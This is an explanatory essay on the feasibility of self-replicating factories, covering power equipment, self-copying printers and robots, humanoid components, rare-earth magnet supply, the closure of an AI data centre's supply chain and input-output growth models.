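An owner with plenty of fuel could use a cruder turbine. In 1939 Brown Boveri built a gas turbine for a power station in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, that ran at about 550 °C without cooled blades. It converted only about 17% of its fuel into electricity, while the best plants today, which also use the exhaust heat, convert more than 60%.

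Transformers have few kinds of components and almost no moving parts. Two copper windings surround an iron core, and alternating current in one creates a changing magnetic field that drives current in the other. The core material that is difficult to make is grain-oriented steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Steelworks roll and heat it so that its crystals line up, which reduces the energy lost each time the field reverses. Builders in the 1880s used ordinary iron sheet, so a self-copying factory could do the same and accept a heavier transformer that wastes more power. Solar plants also need transformers, and a 10 MW plant in the IEA PVPS inventory has four.

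Lithium-ion batteries are harder to simplify. Each cell has two thinly coated metal foils, a porous plastic separator and an electrolyte that water ruins, and the complete pack needs electronics to prevent overcharging. Lead-acid batteries, which date from 1859, need only lead, sulphuric acid, separators and a case. They store roughly a quarter as much energy per kilogram, which is a serious disadvantage in vehicles but not in stationary storage.

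### Waiting times

Buyers of large gas turbines now wait about five years. In August 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW, with deliveries reaching into 2031 (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). If it clears that backlog in five years, it will deliver about 23 GW a year. The wait for small turbines is 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive.

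Demand has grown much faster than production. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that customers now want more than 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. He attributed the shortfall to limited capacity across the whole supply chain. Siemens Energy took 15 GW of new orders in one quarter, and its backlog rose from about 60 GW to 69 GW. This implies that it filled only about 6 GW of orders, less than half of what it took in.

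The industry can make every turbine part, but not fast enough, and money alone cannot quickly fix that. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* names rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest part of the turbine as severe constraints. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that some of these components take years to deliver and that new production capacity will bring no relief before 2028.

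Large transformers, switchgear and high-voltage cables also take several years to arrive after being ordered, according to Power Magazine. Data centres, electrification and the closure of old coal plants add to demand, and manufacturers compete with other industries for copper and electrical steel.

Solar panels show how much faster production can grow when a product consists of many identical pieces. Annual panel production has increased 14-fold in a decade, according to Fraunhofer ISE. The roughly 640 GW added in 2025 will produce about 95 GW averaged over day and night. That is close to the turbine capacity customers now want each year, although turbines can run when the sun isn't shining.

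### Choosing a power source for a closed factory

A factory that draws one megawatt continuously needs 6.7 MW of solar panels at the world's average solar yield, and these weigh about 360 tons. Running through a 14-hour night takes roughly 90 tons of lithium-ion batteries or 400 tons of lead-acid batteries, and long cloudy periods would take more. A one-megawatt gas turbine weighs only a few tons, but at 40% efficiency it burns almost 1,600 tons of gas a year. Within six months, the gas burned outweighs the panels and lead-acid batteries combined.

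| Equipment | Hardest inputs | What a cruder version costs | Fuel and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Pure silicon, metal contacts, clear glass, inverter electronics | More panels for the same power | No fuel, but storage for nights and cloudy weather |
| Gas turbine | Single-crystal blades, large forgings, heat-resistant coatings | More than three times the fuel | A constant supply of fuel |
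| Transformer | Grain-oriented steel, copper, insulation | More weight and wasted power | None |
| Lithium-ion battery | Electrode materials, separator, electrolyte, control chips | About four times the weight, with lead-acid | Provides storage, but needs charging |

Solar panels look like the best choice for a factory that has to make its own power plant, mainly because they return enough energy to be worthwhile even if they are crudely made. If the factory's cells converted only 10% of sunlight instead of 23.2%, and each panel took as much energy to make as before, the energy payback time would rise from one year to 2.3 years. Over thirty years, the panels would still return 13 times the energy invested. With half the output reinvested, the energy supply would allow growth of 22% a year, which is probably faster than the factory could expand its other equipment.

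## Robots and printers that make their own parts

A closed factory also needs machines that can shape parts and assemble them into equipment such as solar panels and transformers. A few machines either shape parts for copies of themselves or assemble the copies. The best known is RepRap, a 3D printer whose free design Adrian Bowyer and others began developing in 2004 at the University of Bath. It melts plastic filament and builds objects from it layer by layer.

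### A printer that prints printers

In May 2008 a RepRap printer made all the plastic parts for a second one except a belt tensioner, which the new machine made for itself in 20 minutes. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the machine makes 48% of its own parts by number, ignoring nuts, bolts and washers. Including these fasteners, which are 73% of all the parts, lowers the figure to 13%. The remaining parts, about 14%, are other bought items.

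Jones and colleagues don't give the printed parts' share by mass, but the volumes and weights they report allow an estimate. The estimate assumes that the parts are solid polylactic acid, a plastic that weighs 1.24 g per millilitre. Real prints often contain air, so the true shares are probably lower.

| How the parts are counted | Share the printer makes |
|---|---|
| By number, with fasteners | 13% |
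| By number, without fasteners | 48% |
| By number, without fasteners, with plain bearings instead of ball bearings | 57% |
| By mass, first version (14 kg) | at most 11% |
| By mass, second version (7 kg) | at most 20% |

The second version weighed half as much as the first, which nearly doubled its closure by mass, but its share by number stayed at 48%. Jones and colleagues also mention that builders could glue the machine together. Gluing would remove the fasteners and raise the share by number from 13%, counting fasteners, to around 48% without the printer making anything new. It would also make the machine harder to repair.

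The RepRap project's own website gives a higher figure of 70%, though it is unclear what this percentage measures. The project expects later versions to make their own circuitry, but not their chips.

The parts a RepRap has to import include motors, electronics, steel rods, toothed belts, the heated nozzle and the power supply. The designers chose their process partly to keep this list short. They rejected printing methods that need lasers or inkjet heads because a RepRap probably couldn't make either, and they avoided metal cutting because it needs heavy cast bases. A person also has to assemble each copy and adjust it with callipers, which are another import. These adjustments can make a copy as accurate as its parent, so errors don't build up over the generations.

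The second version of the printer is fast enough to print a set of its printed parts, 1,110 ml in total, in roughly 58 hours at about 19 ml an hour. Jones and colleagues estimate that the population grew from four machines to about 4,500 in two and a half years, doubling every three months. That total includes machines that people had laser-cut or made on commercial printers, so not all of the growth came from self-copying.

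Bowyer expected people to keep copying the printer because it would make them useful goods, much as bees pollinate clover in return for nectar. People did want the printers, but on Earth a machine that can copy itself has to compete with factories that make the same machine in bulk. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs less.

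### Robots that assemble robots

Laboratory robots have the opposite strength. They put copies of themselves together but make none of the pieces.

| Robot | Pieces supplied for one copy | What the pieces contain |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 2003 | 4 | A controller, two treads, a gripper with sensors |
| Johns Hopkins, 2007 | 6 | Simpler subsystems |
| MIT, 2024 | 8 | Bought servo motors, circuit boards, microcontrollers |
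| Columbia, 2026 (larger of two) | 5 | Two servos, a battery, a microcontroller and ten magnets each |

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built the first two. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group's early student prototypes used LEGO kits and remote control, while the 2003 robot was fully autonomous. Jones and colleagues call the 2003 robot semi-autonomous and give its assembly time as 135 seconds. It used three assembly stations. The later robot, described in Lee and Chirikjian's *Robotic self-replication* (2007), assembled six subsystems in partly structured surroundings.

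Researchers at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms want to make robots that can build large structures and, when a job needs them, more robots. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, by Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, presented an early version in 2022. Despite the title, that version could not reproduce because its magnetic joints were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the centre, told MIT News at the time that a fully autonomous system was still years away.

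*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, by Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, describes the next version, which replaced the magnetic joints with solder. A person handed the robot one module at a time, and the robot stacked them to build a copy of itself. Heaters in the modules melted the solder, and each joint took about six minutes to form. When the stack grew too tall for the first robot to reach the top, the unfinished copy bent over to collect its own last modules. The two robots then built a small beam together, which showed that the copy could do useful work.

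The newest demonstration is less autonomous. In *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person watches the parent robot and steers it with three commands (forward, left and right) until it has picked up enough loose modules. The modules then fold into a copy and break away. The Columbia team did this once with a three-module robot and once with a five-module one. The team has not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy, which the NASA study required even in its first and easiest phase.

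### Why assembly is the easier half

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a measure for how much of the work a self-copying robot really does:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of one supplied part

If the parts differ, he recommends using the most complex one. He suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions and the robots built so far in the tens or hundreds. The second estimate looks too high for some robots. If complexities add up, a robot made of identical modules scores its number of modules, so Columbia's robots score three and five.

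Supplying smaller parts raises the score, but chips limit the increase. Suppose the five-module robot learnt to assemble each module from 100 bought components. If complexity is measured by the number of components, its score would rise from 5 to 500. But if complexity is measured by manufacturing effort, and the microcontroller accounts for half the effort in each module, the score would rise only to 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10. Making the rest of the module from raw materials would not raise it further.

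Chirikjian points out that assembly is also easier when parts are laid out in a neat row rather than a heap, and when they are symmetrical, because there are fewer ways to put them together wrongly. Columbia's modules can join at either end, but they lay scattered about, so the team relied on a person to see where they were.

All of these robots have a closure ratio of zero, since they make none of their own mass. Factories make motors, gears and microelectronics, but making them with something as small as a robot is an unsolved problem. *Evolution of Things* (2011) overstates the problem when it says that, because of these three parts, robots' ability to make their own basic elements was unsolved "even in principle". Suthakorn and Chirikjian write that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble its subsystems from the most fundamental components.

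Combining a RepRap with an assembly robot would therefore still require imported motors and chips. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, is working on 3D-printed motors for this reason. A printable motor would remove one of the largest items from the import list, even if it performed much worse than a bought one.

### The factory where robots build robots

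Machines that make motors are more likely to be found in large factories. In September 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots with almost no human help. Freitas and Zachary report that Fanuc planned to make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment there in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth after five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number.

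A Japanese government study in the 1970s described a factory where ten people would do the work of 750 and make about 2,000 different parts. It listed "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction" among the goals. A smaller system already existed at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, where six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts with three operators and a supervisor. Doing the same work manually would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators.

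Fanuc still uses its own robots to build robots, and it makes its own motors and controllers. The company as a whole had about 10,000 employees and sales of roughly $5 billion in the year to March 2025, or around $500,000 per employee. The 1980 plan implied sales of $1.5 million per employee after five years, or nearly $6 million in today's money.

This doesn't show that the plan failed, because the plan counted only the people in the plant, while the company total includes designers, sales staff and the technicians who repair robots for customers. A plant with almost no workers can still depend on thousands of people elsewhere. Fanuc also buys precision gear reducers from specialists such as Nabtesco, which have their own workers.

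### Humanoids on their own production lines

Makers of humanoid robots have revived the idea of using robots to build more robots. In March 2025 the American start-up Figure announced a factory for up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said that its own robots would help to assemble them and carry materials. In February 2025 its competitor Apptronik made an agreement with the contract manufacturer Jabil. Apptronik's robots would do simple jobs in Jabil's plants, and those plants would eventually make the same robots.

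These were plans for particular tasks. Measuring the share of labour saved would also require knowing how many hours of human work the robots replace and how many hours people spend looking after them. Suppose a humanoid takes 100 hours of human work to build. If robots take over five hours of carrying boxes but need two hours of supervision and repair, they save 3% of the labour. A video of the robots carrying boxes would not show whether they saved any labour.

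The most detailed results come from BMW's factory in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there in about 1,250 hours of operation over some 11 months. That is a real test, although the data are Figure's own. The factory's more than 11,000 employees would work around 18 million hours in that time, so the robots' hours were less than 0.01% of that. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla was not yet using its Optimus humanoids in its factories in any material way.

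Even a humanoid that did all the assembly would mostly be joining bought components.

### Inside a humanoid

Tesla showed the main components of an early Optimus robot in 2022. Its body had 28 actuators, the units that move its joints. The rotary ones had a motor and a gear reducer, and the linear ones had a motor that turns a screw to push a rod. The strongest linear actuator weighed 2.2 kg and could push with 8,000 newtons, enough to lift a piano.

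| Component | What it does | What makes it hard to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | Turns electricity into rotation | Strong magnets, tightly packed copper wire |
| Gear reducer | Trades speed for turning force | Fine teeth on thin, fatigue-resistant steel |
| Roller screw | Turns rotation into a straight push | Ground threads that match each other |
| Bearings | Let shafts turn under load | Very round balls and rollers, smooth tracks |
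| Sensors | Measure angles, forces and surroundings | Finely patterned discs, calibration, chips |
| Battery | Stores energy | Coated foils, dry rooms |
| Computer and motor drives | Control every joint | Chips |

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. The bank made these estimates from outside Tesla, and it gains from interest in the industry because it sells research to investors and does business with the companies it writes about. The estimates suggest that other countries can supply the parts at nearly three times the price, but they do not show whether those countries could supply enough.

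Prices also give little idea of which parts are hard to make. The reducer is a good example. Many robots use a strain wave gear, in which an oval plug presses a thin, flexible steel cup against a rigid ring. Both have teeth, but the cup has slightly fewer, so it creeps round a little with each turn of the motor:

reduction = teeth on the cup ÷ (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the gear reduces speed by a factor of 100, so a motor turning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute. The oval plug bends each part of the cup twice per motor turn, or 360,000 times an hour, so a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. The teeth also have to be accurate. If the joint is off by one sixtieth of a degree, a hand 60 cm away misses its target by 0.17 mm. That error is unnoticeable when picking up a mug but too large for fitting a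 bearing.

A roller screw surrounds a threaded shaft with threaded rollers and puts a nut around them. Without losses, the force would depend only on the motor's torque and on how far the nut moves per turn, known as the lead. Friction takes a share:

force = 2π × efficiency × torque ÷ lead

A screw with a lead of 5 mm and an efficiency of 80% turns each newton metre of torque into about 1,000 newtons of force. The screw can be small because the load spreads over many threads, but only if the threads match closely. A thread that stands a few thousandths of a millimetre too high carries more than its share and wears out first.

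Makers harden the steel and then grind the threads to their final shape. The inside of the nut is particularly awkward to grind because the wheel has to fit into the hole. A 300 mm steel screw grows by about 3.5 thousandths of a millimetre for each degree of warming, so a plant that makes these parts needs rooms with a steady temperature. It also needs thread and gear grinders, and instruments for checking roundness, tooth shape and lead.

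### Machines that make machines

Grinders contain the same kinds of parts that they make. A thread grinder has a precise screw to move its table and precise bearings to hold its spindle. A foundry could cast the grinder's heavy bed, but not the screw or bearings.

A machine tool can make much of another machine tool. In the 1980s, the American hobbyist Dave Gingery published plans for a metal lathe. The builder casts its main parts from scrap aluminium and scrapes them flat by hand, then uses the lathe to help make a milling machine and other tools. Builders still buy the motor, steel bars and fasteners.

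Each generation of machines can copy the faults of the last. If a lathe's guide is bent by 5 thousandths of a millimetre, and each generation passes on the error it inherited and adds the same error again, the sixteenth generation is out by 80 thousandths. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total typically grows with the square root of the number of generations, to about 20 thousandths.

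Builders can find some of these errors without a better instrument, as with the three-plate method for flat surfaces. To test a carpenter's square, they draw a line along it, flip it over and draw a second line from the same point. Any gap between the lines shows twice the square's error. Similarly, bearing makers roll a batch of balls with abrasive between two heavy grooved plates. The largest balls and highest spots wear down first, so the balls become round to a finer tolerance than the machine itself.

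To make precise bearings and screws, a closed factory would need skilled work, many repetitions and a long list of tools, and each tool would take up capacity that the factory could otherwise use to copy itself. These parts, like chips, are therefore good candidates for import.

### From ore to magnet

Most humanoid motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. The magnetic crystal is about 27% neodymium, 72% iron and 1% boron by mass. Makers usually replace some of the neodymium with praseodymium, a similar element from the same ore. Magnets that must stay strong in a hot motor also contain a little dysprosium or terbium.

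1. A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the minerals that hold the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals.
2. Acid or alkali breaks down the minerals and brings the rare earths into solution.
3. The solution flows past an oily solvent in a long row of tanks. Each tank shifts the mixture slightly, because some rare earths prefer the solvent a little more than others.
4. The plant turns the separated elements into oxides, and electrolysis in molten salt turns the oxides into metal.
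5. A furnace melts the metal with iron and boron, and the alloy cools quickly into thin flakes.
6. Hydrogen makes the flakes brittle, and jets of gas grind them to grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across.
7. A press compacts the powder in a magnetic field, which lines up the grains.
8. A vacuum furnace sinters the block at a little over 1,000 °C, so the grains fuse without melting completely.
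9. Grinders cut the block to shape, a coating protects it from rust, and a strong pulse of current magnetises it.

Separation takes the most equipment. Suppose that each tank can improve the ratio of two neighbouring elements by a factor of 1.5. To split an equal mixture into two products that are each 99.9% pure, the ratio has to change from 1:999 at one end of the row to 999:1 at the other. That takes at least

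ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln 1.5 = 34 tanks

Real plants need many more, since they have to keep drawing off product and separate several elements. Magnet makers avoid one of the hardest steps by using neodymium and praseodymium as a mixture, and a closed factory could do the same.

A humanoid robot needs only a small amount of rare earths. One with 3 kg of magnets needs about 0.9 kg, which takes about 140 kg of ore if the ore contains 6% rare-earth oxides, neodymium and praseodymium make up 18% of those oxides, and 70% is recovered. This also leaves the factory with more than 4 kg of cerium, lanthanum and other oxides for each kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium oxides.

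### The controls of 2025

China makes around 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. The rules covered the heat-resistant magnets in many motors, although neodymium was not on the list.

China issued licences slowly, and its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan for several days. Musk said in April that the controls had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Exports recovered over the summer as China issued more licences.

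In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which added five elements and would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. A month later it suspended them for one year, but the April licensing rules stayed in force. Manufacturers could therefore get magnets again, but they still depended on China for them.

The United States has begun paying for its own supply of rare earths. In July 2025 its defence department guaranteed the mining company MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, nearly twice the market price at the time. The humanoid above needs about a kilogram of oxide, so the higher price would add roughly $50 to its cost, which a robot maker could easily pay. A shortage would be a bigger problem, because a robot can't move without its magnets and new separation plants take years to build.

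### Motors without rare earths

Ferrite magnets, the dark ceramic kind on many refrigerators, consist mainly of iron oxide with some strontium or barium. They are cheap and easy to make, but their field is about a third as strong as a neodymium magnet's, so a ferrite motor must be about three times as large to give the same torque with the same current. Other motors need no permanent magnets. An induction motor creates its field with current, and a reluctance motor pulls on shaped pieces of steel. Both work well in large machines but are usually heavier and less efficient at the size of a robot's joint.

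Extra weight is a particular problem for a machine that has to carry its own motors. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid has 10 kg of motors, and the motor mass it needs is proportional to its total mass. The other 50 kg stay the same, and motors make up a sixth of the robot:

total mass = 50 kg ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 60 kg

If each motor has to weigh three times as much for the same torque, the share rises to a half:

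total mass = 50 kg ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 100 kg

The motors now weigh 50 kg, five times as much as before. The frame and battery would probably have to grow as well. The designer could use smaller motors with more gearing, but then the robot would move more slowly and depend even more on its reducers.

This is less of a problem for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because its heaviest motors can sit in the base, and it is almost no problem for a lathe. To avoid rare earths, a factory could therefore do most of its work with fixed machines and carts on rails, and either import a few kilograms of magnets for its walking robots or have no walking robots.

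## A data centre and the industry needed to replace it

An AI data centre needs many of the products that are hardest to make, including advanced chips, transformers, batteries, and turbines or solar panels for power. Its racks hold servers, and each server contains several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. All this equipment wears out, so a data centre without suppliers would last only as long as its parts and spares.

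*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives typical costs for a data centre. A server with eight GPUs draws about 12 kW and costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. A data centre with 80,000 such servers would cost $34 billion and draw 960 MW, roughly the output of a large power station.

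The table splits this cost using the shares in Binder's appendix, which he wrote with heavy help from AI and calls less polished than his main text. The service lives are assumptions, and the last column shows each cost divided by its service life.

| Input | Share of cost | Cost ($ billion) | Assumed life (years) | Replacement per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 49% | 16.7 | 5 | 3.3 |
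| Circuit boards, network equipment and other items | 27% | 9.2 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 10% | 3.4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Machinery, such as chillers and pumps | 7% | 2.4 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Building | 7% | 2.4 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100% | 34.0 | | 4.9 |

Chips make up half of the data centre's cost but more than two-thirds of its yearly replacement cost. Owners often replace chips because newer ones are better, but an isolated data centre could keep its chips until they failed. If the chips lasted ten years, replacements would cost $3.2 billion a year in total, and chips would still be about half of that.

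The estimates below count closure by value because counting it by mass would be misleading. If a wafer yields 30 usable GPUs, the data centre's 640,000 GPUs take about 21,000 wafers, which weigh 2.7 tons. If the whole site weighs 200,000 tons, a system that made everything except this silicon would have a closure of 99.999% by mass, but the copy it built could not run any AI models.

### Widening the boundary

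The site alone has a closure of zero because it makes none of its own equipment. It also imports 8.4 billion kWh of electricity a year. AI systems running there might plan repairs or order parts, but that would add to information closure, not matter closure.

Adding a power plant to a data centre improves only its energy closure. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre already gets power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). At 55% efficiency, a gas plant for the 960 MW data centre would burn about 1.1 million tons of gas a year. Solar power would need no fuel, but it would take about 350,000 tons of panels and 86,000 tons of lithium-ion batteries at the yields and weights given earlier. In both cases the generating equipment comes from outside, so the closure ratio stays at zero.

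Adding a chip plant is the first step that raises it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* estimates that a plant making 20,000 advanced wafers a month costs $25–35 billion. Suppose it costs $30 billion and the gas plant costs $2.4 billion. A copy of the whole system then costs $66.4 billion, and the chip plant supplies $16.7 billion of that:

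closure by value = 16.7 ÷ (34 + 2.4 + 30) = 25%

This figure is generous because it credits the plant with the full price of the chips. Part of that price pays for wafers, gases and design work from outside, and the memory chips would normally need a different plant. The figure would rise to 46% if the chip plant were left off the list of things to copy, but leaving it off would be the same mistake as judging River Rouge only by its cars.

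The plant is also far too large for one data centre. It could make 640,000 GPUs in just over a month, and if GPUs last five years, it could supply 56 data centres of that size. Including all 56 inside the boundary would raise closure to 45% without any new process, because there would be more chips to set against the cost of the plant.

The next step adds the companies that make the chip tools, turbines, transformers and chillers. Tools and equipment account for 62% of the cost in TSMC's plan, which would be $18.6 billion of the $30 billion plant. All the equipment that these companies would supply comes to about $26 billion. Their own factories also have to be counted, assuming a cost of $20 billion, though nobody seems to have published a figure. If the companies make all of their products from scratch and build half of their own factories, closure is 61%. If they buy 80% of their inputs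 from outside the boundary, as ASML does, and build none of their own factories, closure is 25%, no better than before.

| Boundary | Made inside | Main imports | Closure by value | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site alone | Computing | All equipment, electricity | 0% | Exact |
| With a gas power plant | Electricity | All equipment, fuel | 0% | Exact |
| With a chip plant | Chips | Chip tools, wafers, chemicals, power equipment | 25% | Rough, probably too high |
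| With equipment makers | Chip tools, turbines, transformers, chillers | Metals, chemicals, many components | 25–61% | Little more than a guess |
| With materials and mining | Metals, glass, silicon, chemicals, fuel | Vehicles, software, parts from omitted suppliers | Unknown | No basis for a figure |

Adding mines, smelters and chemical plants would remove most of the remaining imports, but these need trucks, explosives, conveyor belts and many other inputs. The boundary would then contain much of an industrial economy, so counting suppliers one at a time would no longer be practical.

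### What each industry buys from every other

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses every five years, but the tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed ones are for 2017.

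The basic equation is:

x = Ax + y

Here x is the total output of each industry, A lists what each industry uses up per dollar of output, and y is what remains for everyone else. Suppose that there are only two industries. Each dollar of machinery uses up $0.20 of machinery and $0.10 of chips, and each dollar of chips uses up $0.40 of machinery and $0.20 of chips. If the industries produce $100 million of machinery and $50 million of chips, the equations are:

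machinery: 100 = (0.2 × 100) + (0.4 × 50) + 60

chips: 50 = (0.1 × 100) + (0.2 × 50) + 30

The two industries supply each other and still have $60 million of machinery and $30 million of chips left over.

They can do this only if each uses up less of its own product than it makes, and if:

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) > 0.4 × 0.1

Economists call this the Hawkins–Simon condition. The left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.04, so the industries meet it easily. The right side divided by the left is 0.0625, so delivering a dollar of chips takes machinery whose own production uses up about six cents of chips. If a dollar of chips needed $0.90 of machinery and a dollar of machinery needed $0.80 of chips, making the machinery would use up $1.13 of chips for every dollar delivered, and the industries could keep going only with outside supplies.

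John von Neumann, who also imagined the self-copying machine in a sea of parts, extended this reasoning to growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states one of his assumptions, which amounts to qualitative closure: each material in the system must be the output of at least one process. The model's growth factor is the largest ratio of output to input that all materials can reach at once. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, the economy can expand if this factor is above one and must contract if it is below one. A shortage of a single essential input is therefore enough to limit the growth of the whole economy.

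### What broad categories hide

Real tables are much coarser than von Neumann's model requires. Binder uses 398 industries, so each one covers thousands of products, and a dollar spent on any product in an industry counts the same. The "optical instruments" industry could double its output by making more binoculars, which would not help a lithography company whose only supplier of mirrors was already at full capacity.

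Measuring inputs by value makes this worse, because critical inputs can be cheap. The etching gas C₄F₆ would barely show up in a table of the chemical industry, but a shortage could cost memory makers billions.

Binder's calculation also counts imported equipment as domestic, because it treats the economy as closed and assigns each type of equipment to the industry that normally makes it. A Dutch lithography machine in an American plant, for example, counts as something American industry could make. This is reasonable for studying how fast industry in general could grow, but it does not show that the United States could supply itself.

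More detailed tables can give a higher growth rate. When Binder used international tables with only 45 industries, the growth rate he calculated for the United States was 11% lower than with 398. Broad categories average fast-growing industries with slow ones, so a growing economy cannot concentrate on the fast ones. But even 398 industries are far less detailed than a list of parts, where a single missing item could reduce growth to zero.

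### Labour as an input

The equation x = Ax + y leaves out the labour used by the two industries above. Suppose that every $1 million of output takes four workers in the machinery industry and two in the chip industry. Making $1 million of chips for sale then takes 5.3 workers, including those who make each industry's inputs, and half of the 5.3 make machinery. Automating the whole chip industry would cut the total to 2.7.

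Job figures in company plans cover only nearby workers. Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, reports that the first phase of a planned Texas chip plant represents more than $16.8 billion of investment and should create 3,000 jobs. That is $5.6 million per job, which makes production look almost fully automated because the count excludes the people elsewhere who design and build the plant's tools. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues more generally that skilled labour is often a major part of the value of complex equipment when its whole supply chain is counted.

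Labour also complicates Friedman's argument that existing factories prove closure is possible because they evidently produced one another. Freitas and Merkle discuss the objection that an economy includes humans, and its factories would soon stop if people stopped having children. They reply that if medicine eliminated ageing, an economy of people who never reproduced could carry on indefinitely, and that an economy that produces all of its own physical structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

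The reply about ageing removes the need for new workers but not for existing ones, so it doesn't apply to factories without people. The other reply is right about matter closure, since a remotely controlled factory can make all of its own parts. But it covers only the control that people provide, and in real factories they also carry, connect, clean and repair things. Installing the first High-NA lithography machine took 250 engineers six months. Machines would need actuators that could do all of this work, as well as something to control them.

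Friedman's proof therefore makes it very unlikely that any physical input is impossible to produce. It also shows that machines could produce every input without people only if they could take over every job in the chain, including jobs that companies have never written down.

### The smallest industry that could close

The minimum size of a self-sufficient economy depends on equipment that cannot be scaled down and on skills that take a person years to learn. Input-output tables cannot give this minimum, because their equation, x = Ax + y, still holds if every number in x and y is divided by a million, even though nobody can build a chip plant at a millionth of the size.

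Estimates of how many people would be needed differ by a factor of almost a million. Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) compares the working hours a colony needs for survival with the hours its members have available, and arrives at 110 people. In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross considered how many specialists a modern economy depends on, and guessed that maintaining current technology would take about 100 million people. The gap is mostly because Salotti's settlers only have to stay alive. Stross's figure is more relevant to replacing a data centre, but it is an informed guess that isn't based on a model.

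Another way to estimate the industry's size is to count the machines it needs. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month needs about four EUV machines, allowing for stoppages. If each machine lasts 20 years, the plant needs a new one every five years on average. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, which is 240 times that rate. A self-sufficient system with one such chip plant would therefore need something like ZEISS's mirror works just to supply the mirrors for one machine every five years.

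A smaller industry may still be possible. It could work slowly, share tools between products, or use older chips made without EUV light. But copying today's data centre with today's methods would leave a small economy with a lot of expensive, idle equipment. Nobody has yet shown how far redesigning the products could reduce this.

### How fast a closed industry might grow

If machines could do all the work, industry could in principle grow much faster than it does now. Forethought, a research organisation, describes how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion*. AI systems would first direct human workers, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually use very small machines that copy themselves within days or weeks. Forethought expects robot factories to double about once a year with current physical technology.

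*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a capable robot could earn 200% of its price each year after $25,000 of running costs, and so pay for itself in less than six months. Binder is more optimistic, estimating that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would save $263,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

A robot that pays for itself in six weeks earns enough to buy another, but manufacturers can build the second one that quickly only if they have the motors, gears and chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the speed at which factories can build robots would limit growth at first. The financial return mainly shows how hard investors would try to raise that limit.

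Binder's input-output calculation deals with the limit more directly. For a single industry, the maximum growth rate would be:

growth = (1 − goods used up − wear) ÷ equipment needed

All of these amounts are per dollar of yearly output. If a dollar of output uses up $0.50 of goods and needs $0.80 of machines and buildings, 10% of which wear out each year, growth is (1 − 0.50 − 0.08) ÷ 0.80, or about 53% a year. Binder's version does this for 398 industries at once, with two more for robots and computing. He adds further costs step by step, assuming that factories run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance:

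| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

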